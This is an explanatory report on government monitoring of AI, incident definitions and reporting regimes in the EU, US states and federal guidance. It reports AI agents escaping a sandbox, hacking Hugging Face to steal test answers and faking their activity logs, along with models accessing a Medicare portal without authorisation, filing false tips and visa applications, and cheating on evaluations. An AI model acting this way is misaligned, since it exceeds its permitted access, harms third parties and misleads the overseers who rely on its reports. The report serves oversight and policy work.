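# How governments monitor AI in use and detect harms: incident reporting and technical units

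## What it means for a government to monitor AI in use

For a government, monitoring AI in use means learning how AI systems behave once people rely on them, finding out when they cause harm, and deciding what to do about it. The basic unit of monitoring is the incident, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Many incidents involve both a developer, which builds the model or system, and a deployer, such as a hospital or welfare office, which uses it in its own work or service.

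### Why tests before release leave a gap

Developers and some government institutes test AI models before release. Testers look for the failures they have thought of, but millions of users encounter others, partly because they have far more conversations with the model than testers do. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 5,000 conversations, but it will appear about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

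A larger test would not close the whole gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that testers mostly work in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

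When a fault appears in use, the evidence is usually in a company's logs. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe an information asymmetry in which firms build, test and use the products, while regulators have little expertise of their own and trade secrecy keeps much of the information from them. Governments therefore tend to learn of faults late, and often by accident. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said that the US government typically learns of AI failures from media reports.

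A case in 2026 unfolded similarly. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), a model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI had known about the access for about a month before it sent the notice, which went to a general public inbox.

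### The monitoring loop

There are six steps between the start of a harm and its end. An invented case illustrates them. A local benefits office runs a chatbot that a software supplier built on a large developer's model. On 1 March the supplier installs an update, after which the chatbot answers from last year's rules. It tells carers with part-time jobs that they cannot claim an allowance they qualify for under the new rules.

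| Step | In the invented case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A harm begins | The update goes in and the wrong advice starts | 1 March |
| 2. Someone notices | A supervisor at the office connects several complaints | 30 April |
| 3. The government is told | The office reports the fault to the national regulator | 4 May |
| 4. The cause is analysed | Engineers trace the fault to a missing rules file | 20 May |
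| 5. A decision is made | The regulator orders the supplier to correct every copy | 27 May |
| 6. A measure takes effect | The corrected version goes live | 3 June |

Detection delay is the time from the start of a harm until someone who can act on it notices, which is 60 days in this case. Response delay is the time from detection until a corrective measure takes effect, including notification, analysis and decision. In this case, it is another 34 days.

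Suppose a carer rang the office in March and a call handler logged the complaint as a misunderstanding. A signal existed, but nobody able to act on the harm had recognised it, so it had not been detected. This harm is also hard to see because people who believe the chatbot never apply, so they receive no refusal to appeal. Offices and regulators receive many weak signals like the March call and need to triage them, which means sorting them by credibility and severity to decide which to investigate.

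The supervisor could switch the chatbot off on 30 April, before anyone knows the cause, which would cut the response delay for this one office to a few hours. But if forty other offices bought the same product, their chatbots would go on giving the wrong answer until someone who can see all of them steps in. The need for someone in that position is the main reason to involve a government, even where the deployer is itself a public body. *AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane from the British nonprofit Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends that the UK government start with a system for reporting incidents in its own public services, where a faulty system could wrongly cut off benefits or misgrade exams.

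The split between delays in detection and delays in notification varies from case to case. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), which identifies at least three separate clocks in the episode. Detection took nearly all of the time, so a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have saved a few days at most. In the Medicare case, such a deadline could have saved about a month. Notification also doesn't always reach someone who can act. Emails and texts used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed further delays in Canberra.

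### Companies, markets and a whole technology

A company can monitor its own system, a regulator can monitor a market, and a government can monitor a whole technology. In the invented case, the supplier might check a sample of the chatbot's answers against the current rules each week. This is the narrowest form of post-market monitoring, which means collecting information on how a product behaves after release. The report by Rao and colleagues covers only monitoring of this scope, which includes checking whether a system still works as intended, resists attack and misuse, and complies with the rules.

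*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor their AI systems in production. Developers of large models do more. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that AI labs already track a range of measures of model behaviour and use. If both are right, monitoring is weakest among deployers, especially small ones such as the benefits office.

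A market regulator monitors every product of a given type, no matter who made it. It can do this directly, as the US road-safety agency does with vehicles, or it can require companies to monitor and report. Relying on companies uses systems that industry already runs, but *AI Model Registries* notes that the government then sees less of the process.

Monitoring a whole technology means asking how widely it has spread, who depends on it and what it will soon be able to do. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments collect usage figures by sector, partly to spot over-reliance on a few systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, so that governments know when to restrain development. None of this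 would have caught the chatbot's fault, but with good usage figures the regulator might have known which other offices to warn.

The information needed for monitoring is spread across a supply chain. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer from the host, whose computers run the model, and from the application developer, who builds what the user sees. The host and the application developer both receive usage data, but their customers expect them to keep it private. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a deployer can run everything on its own machines, and the original developer may receive no usage data. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concludes that incident reporting should cover the whole chain, not just the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

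### Four inputs to public capacity

What a government can learn and do depends on reports, signals from outside, technical staff, and legal powers to demand information.

Developers, deployers and users submit reports, either because they are required to or voluntarily. Whoever sets up a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may submit one, and who can read it. An event is reported only if someone notices it and is willing to describe it.

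Complaints, news stories, court filings and researchers' findings fill some of the gaps that reports leave. Shaffer Shane counts more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets have recorded since 2014. These outside sources have mattered more than formal channels in the most serious recent cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, traces public knowledge of those cases to independent researchers, AI firms, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators.

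Governments then need people to interpret the material. A technical unit is a government team of engineers and scientists that tests AI systems, analyses data or investigates incidents. These teams are small compared with the industry they monitor. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for fiscal year 2024 with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic.

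Legal powers matter most when a company does not want to share information. Voluntary cooperation is lighter and more flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that it depends on goodwill and may overrepresent the companies most willing to talk. They cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys, as one model for compulsion. They add that mandatory requests work only if the government knows enough to ask for the right information, so legal powers are of little use without staff. In the United States, Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when models break out of their test environments.

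### Where the idea came from

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long collected reports of accidents and close calls to learn from them. In late 2018 the machine-learning safety researcher Sean McGregor began work on a similar public collection for AI, which became the AI Incident Database, because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Stein and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that accident investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it.

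*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, is an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time so that changes become visible. Their leading example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later NIST evaluated more than a hundred such systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such findings continuously, starting with small pilots that included a national record of concrete harms from AI systems.

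They also described the most natural way for their scheme to fail. A government might fund a "measurement body" with no link to the officials who make decisions, and the body would then produce information that doesn't meet those officials' needs. To avoid this, they proposed that each pilot answer a stated policy need. Without that link, a unit could detect harms sooner while the government takes as long as before to respond.

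Whittlestone and Clark did not propose giving governments privileged access to companies, and this limit is a bigger problem now than when they wrote. Governments would learn only what an ordinary customer could. That works for finding bias in a product already on sale, but it would not have revealed the Medicare access, which took place inside OpenAI's own training and evaluation.

Their forecast of what would happen if governments did nothing has held up better. They expected the information gap to widen until events surprised policymakers into passing laws in a hurry. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Within days, according to Hoefer, a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for disclosing incidents and told developers to disclose them immediately. The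 surprise fits the forecast, though the US measures so far are instructions and voluntary practices, not laws.

### First step or burden

Supporters regard incident reporting as the cheapest way to start regulating AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. A company pays for reporting only when something goes wrong, and the authority mostly receives reports instead of inspecting everyone. Licensing and audits, by contrast, need staff and money from the start. Regulators also do not have to list every possible harm in advance. They can pass what they learn to agencies that already have the power to act, so a new AI law may not be needed.

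Critics doubt that the data will be worth the trouble. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and that disclosure mandates sometimes yield little useful information. He also expects reports to invite lawsuits. Hoefer, who favours reporting, sees the same problem, because a candid account of what failed and when the company knew is as useful to a plaintiff as it is to engineers. Jeanmarie answers that a company that takes part in reporting and acts on the lessons has documented its own diligence. That is a fair reply for a company that acted promptly, but it is less reassuring for one whose report would show that it knew about a problem and delayed.

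Stein and colleagues list other objections: users put private matters into their prompts, usage data is commercially valuable, and a published account of a failure could show someone how to repeat it deliberately.

The supporters concede much of this. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague duties can overwhelm a system with poor data. Bommasani and colleagues report low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They also cite an estimate that running the US scheme for cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are likely far larger. Reporting is therefore cheap mainly for those who report. Governments spend their money on reading and investigating the reports, and the critics' point about low-value data applies most to that work.

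So both camps lean towards a narrow core of incidents. Thierer would focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. Gailmard and colleagues would at first make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports. There is still disagreement about how far to go beyond that core. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, because Californian officials found that even the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, fell below the state's threshold. Jeanmarie's mandatory list includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but a list like that would not require the benefits office to report its chatbot.

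## Which events count as reportable incidents

How a reporting law defines an incident determines much of what a government will hear about. A company can lawfully leave an event unreported if it falls outside the definition. The definition also affects what companies monitor and investigate, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They compared the main definitions and found a basic split over whether near misses count.

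OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case, because the existing definitions give different answers about it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To find the limit of their ability, it ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents built on the models got out of the environment, searched online for the answers to their test, and from about 11 July broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they suspected the answers were stored. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents had instructions to hack the targets in the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

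Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Two further facts matter for the law. First, an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Second, in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what that meant.

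The table sets out how each definition treats harm, severity and testing, and where the breach falls.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | How severe? | Testing and internal use | The breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | Any harm of the listed kinds | Covered | Probably counts |
| AI Incident Database | No | Any | No exclusion | Counts |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Serious, except for breaches of rights law | Disputed | Disputed |
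| California, New York and Illinois, "critical safety incident" | In three of four categories | Bodily injury at the least, in those three | Not excluded, except some tests for deception | California says no |
| US federal guidance, "control incident" | No | "Significant" actions | Covered | Counts |
| US federal guidance, "control near-miss" | No | A foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Covered | Went beyond this |

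### The broad definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its definition as a common reference for governments. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. This includes harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. The definition sets no minimum severity. Because it covers development, a test that goes wrong qualifies if it causes harm, and the intrusion probably did harm Hugging Face's property. The agents' internet access in late May would qualify only if it had harmed somebody.

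The AI Incident Database, a public collection that Sean McGregor started, has a looser standard. It accepts "near harm" as well as harm, and the harm need only be alleged. This suits an archive built largely from news stories, because its editors cannot establish the facts themselves, but it would work less well as a legal duty because companies would have to report accusations they believed to be false. Neither the OECD nor the database can require a company to report anything.

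In October 2026 three US agencies, the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance calls these "super intelligence" agents, after the current administration's term for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits its operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be implicit. The actions can occur in development, evaluation or use, and they count even if nobody outside the company is affected.

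The word "uninstructed" matters because an agent that obeys a command an attacker has hidden in a web page is following an instruction. The agencies therefore do not treat this as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. The breach was both, but an agent that made an unauthorised payment, or moved a machine it was not supposed to touch, would cause a control incident without any hacking.

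A control near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. The agencies therefore look at how close an event came to a loss of control, while the AI Incident Database looks at how close it came to harm. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment and then does nothing. The OECD would record no incident, the database might record a near harm, and under the federal guidance the escape would be a full control incident if it was significant. Adding up "near misses" from several sources therefore combines different kinds of events.

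The breach clearly counts as an incident under the federal standard, and the internet access in May was arguably a control incident too. But the agencies published the standard three months after the breach, and companies don't have to follow it.

### The state laws and the deception category

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do impose a duty. They apply to developers of frontier models, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three define a critical safety incident identically. New York had earlier planned a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, but switched to California's wording before the law was final. A developer therefore has one definition to learn for three states, and any gap in it is a gap in all three. The four categories are:

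1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Catastrophic here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

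The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the deception category could have applied. California officials concluded that it did not. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

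California's AI law excludes evaluations only in the deception category, and only when the tests are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. If a model under evaluation caused a death after its developer lost control of it, the developer would have to report the death. Some press accounts described the exclusion more broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

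In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined each part of the deception category and found every part uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say that they used every available means to solve the task, and nothing published at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The behaviour arguably fell outside a test designed to provoke it, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills raise the potential for disaster, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a breach with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass casualties.

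Evidence published after Snow testified strengthens the case for deception. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings from its inquiry into the breach. Mission Local reports that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks far more like deceiving a developer than anything known in July. The catastrophic-risk requirement would still be an obstacle, although OpenAI itself has called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder to argue that the event showed little about future danger.

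The sequence exposes a drafting flaw that matters more than the verdict on this case. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company determine whether agents hid their actions, and how much danger those actions revealed, before it must send the state even a short notice. Those questions take an investigation to answer, and the notice is meant to let the state start finding out. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report but no longer require them. Companies would also report events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of their safety measures. Since a report under the current laws needs little more than a date and a brief summary, they think reporting a wider range of events would be a modest burden.

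In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach and called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Yet in the view of the state's own emergency office, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to it.

Large frontier developers must also send California's emergency office periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could describe dangerous tendencies before those tendencies cause an incident, but they cover only what developers chose to assess.

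### Whether EU law reaches an unreleased model

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a serious incident under the EU AI Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The part on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so a small infringement could in principle qualify. The most likely grounds for counting the breach as a serious incident are harm to property and, if the private data included personal data, infringement of fundamental rights.

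How severe the harm must be is unsettled. When OpenAI did not file a formal report on a different security incident, known as RubyGems, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the AI Act is not quite clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is of limited help because it covers high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, while developers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a separate article. The draft describes incident reporting as an early warning system, but a definition that requires actual harm delays the first warning until after someone has been hurt.

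The sharper dispute is over whether the Act applies at all to a model still being tested. Article 2(8), quoted in an analysis by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and that the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that the company does not have to report incidents involving a model it never releases.

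The Commission disagrees, at least where a model escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that calling an escaped agent "put into service" would be a stretch. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

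Others support the Commission's position with a different argument. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research reasons that a company that uses a model internally has deployed it, so the exemption for earlier development no longer applies, though it concedes that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain. This argument is stronger for a model that writes a company's code every day than for one that is only being tested.

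Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so a regulator did not have to rely on the research model alone. A future breach might involve only unreleased models, and whether it was reportable would then depend entirely on the disputed reading.

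Even if the Commission wins, its reading covers only escapes that affect the EU market. OpenAI would have had nothing to report in late May, when the agents had reached the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. The EU's voluntary code of practice may go further, because developers that sign its safety chapter agree to track and report serious incidents through the whole life of a model, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For those companies, this removes the doubt about whether incidents during testing count, though they only have to report serious ones.

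### The argument over near misses

The late-May episode is the best evidence for reporting events that have harmed nobody. If OpenAI had been required to report it, an outside authority could have asked, six weeks before the break-in, why agents were reaching the internet from a closed environment. Even then, the authority might not have learned of it, because the warning did not reach the right people inside OpenAI and the staff responsible for filing a report might not have known there was anything to report.

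Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only after mass death or enormous damage, the government will learn nothing from them that it would not learn from the news. Near misses reveal information that would otherwise stay hidden, and companies can act on it while it is still easy to do so. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries formally collect reports of near misses to help detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

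One objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", and if each attempt to get round a restriction were a near miss, a large developer could generate thousands in a single round of testing. Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking the many alerts from monitoring systems is already a considerable burden on companies' staff. A government office with a few engineers would find the volume even harder to handle. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring fast notice of a small number of severe events and letting companies describe the rest in periodic reports with aggregated data. A regulator would learn more from a quarterly count of attempted escapes, with a few described in detail, than from ten thousand separate forms.

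Vague definitions are harder to fix through procedure. The federal definition depends on what counts as a "significant" action and a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and two honest companies could interpret those terms very differently. The agencies advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores to future work. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but under a law with penalties, companies would not know what they had to report, and cautious ones would report far more than others. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to give an agency limited power to refine the definition as it learns which events are worth reporting. Until then, a short list of concrete events, such as any unauthorised connection from a closed test environment to the internet, would be easier to follow than a general standard.

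The most troubling objection is that companies would learn to monitor less, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses and have more to explain. Arnold and Llerena give the related example of a duty to report that arises only from a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. They also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

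A developer that doesn't look for incidents could comply with even a very broad definition of a reportable incident and still report nothing. After OpenAI went public about the breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents at their own firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang. Google, for example, said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

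A duty to report near misses needs a duty to monitor alongside it. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies submit anonymous, combined figures so that they don't risk punishment for finding a problem. But a regulator that cannot tell which company had the near miss cannot ask it to fix the cause, so anonymity makes more sense for the periodic counts than for an actual escape.

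### Who is outside the frontier laws

Arnold and Llerena want the state laws to cover more of what happens inside developers' laboratories, while Matias and Zhang want reporting along the whole supply chain. In their memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang point out that the RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them. A regulator can learn little about an agent from those figures, they argue, because its danger also depends on how much autonomy it has, which tools it can use and where it runs. A less capable model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions.

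Matias and Zhang's most striking example involves no frontier developer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, and that it could adapt its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the models' original developers would probably see nothing. Matias and Zhang also count hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026, and half of the downloaded tools were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

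A wider law would cover many organisations that have never written an incident report. Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from different companies would be hard to compare. They see another obstacle in the RAISE Act, which already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend shared infrastructure that makes reports easy to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

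A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which developers California's law covers. The law would still apply only to developers, so it would not cover the benefits office with the faulty chatbot.

That chatbot is the opposite case from the breach. It harms people who need the money, yet the state laws don't cover it because nobody dies, and the federal guidance doesn't cover it because no agent exceeded its limits. The EU's duty for high-risk systems would apply only if the chatbot counted as high-risk, and a tool that gives general advice without deciding claims might not. The OECD's definition fits it well, since the wrong advice plausibly harms a community, but that definition doesn't oblige the office to tell anyone.

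### When one fault harms many people

Even a complete list of reportable events would not define what counts as a single event. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since there is no agreement on when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm from one model spread over many people and deployments.

Whether losses are counted by person, by office or by fault can decide whether a threshold is met. Suppose a supplier's update introduces a fault into a chatbot used in 41 offices, and the chatbot misadvises 50 carers at each office, who each lose €300 a month for three months. Each carer loses €900, which few people would call serious harm to property under the EU AI Act. The loss is €45,000 per office, and about €1.8 million across all 2,050 carers. If each office judges only its own cases, perhaps none of them will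 report, and the supplier may be the only one able to see the total.

Counting incidents by cause would solve this case, but the cause is often unknown when a report is due, so 41 offices might report 41 incidents that later turn out to be one. OpenAI counts the breach as one incident, although the agents also used accounts on four other online services, each of which could reasonably count its own. The OECD's phrase "series of events" permits either choice. A reporting form could avoid forcing that choice by asking separately for the suspected fault, the number of deployments that share it and the number of people affected. A regulator could then merge reports as the cause became clear.

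## How mandatory and voluntary reports reach governments

The main regimes differ on which authority a company must tell about a reportable incident, how soon and in how much detail. A frontier developer could therefore have to report one event to the EU, California and New York on three timetables. Each fixed deadline starts only when somebody knows about the incident, so the deadlines don't speed up detection.

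| Regime | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Fines |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Fines, since August 2026 |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or any suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million, for large developers |
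| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | State authorities | Up to $3 million in New York |
| US federal channel | Developers, voluntarily | Immediately, on White House instructions | Process still in design | None |
| China, cyber incidents | Network operators | 4 hours for most | Cyberspace authorities | Penalties under existing law |

### High-risk systems in the EU

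Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each member state where the incident occurred. Providers must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

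Few providers will understand a failure within two days, so the Act lets them file an incomplete report and finish it later. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider unsure whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report.

In some cases the reporting deadline runs from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider does not yet know about it. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot counted as high-risk and its wrong advice as a serious incident. The supervisor noticed the problem on 30 April, so the report could be due by 15 May, and the supplier would depend on the office to tell it about the problem.

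The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect them. National authorities must follow confidentiality rules, and Article 73 does not require anyone to publish a report.

Seven days is a demanding limit. The benefits office told the regulator on 4 May, so the regulator would have had to act by 11 May, nine days before engineers found the cause, a missing rules file. The regulator could still have warned the other offices or told the supplier to suspend the chatbot.

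### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 73 has almost no practical force for now because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows the old and new dates side by side.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and what their providers must do, start later. They apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, education and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. On the most natural reading, no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the duty to report incidents does not yet cover any system.

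The number of systems covered will also grow slowly. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the benefits office bought its chatbot in 2026 and the supplier never redesigned it, the supplier might not have to report anything for four years.

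The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office will receive them where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, and where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. The reporting deadlines stay the same. After receiving a report, the AI Office must promptly inform the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. That provision does not mention the authority in the member state where the harm occurred, although victims are more likely to complain there.

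The simplification therefore most helps large developers, which have the biggest legal departments, by letting them report incidents in their own products to a single recipient. The chatbot's supplier builds on another company's model, so it would still have to report to the authority in every country where the fault caused a serious incident.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't release a draft until 26 September, and the consultation ran until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the draft.

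The delay has had little effect so far, because there is nothing to report yet, but providers will need a final version well before December 2027. The draft would limit reportable infringements of fundamental rights to those that interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, although the Act's wording has no such limit. The European Commission reasons that, without this limit, authorities could receive a flow of reports that require no action.

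### Frontier models in the EU

The separate channel for general-purpose models already operates. Article 55 applies to models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Providers of these models must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

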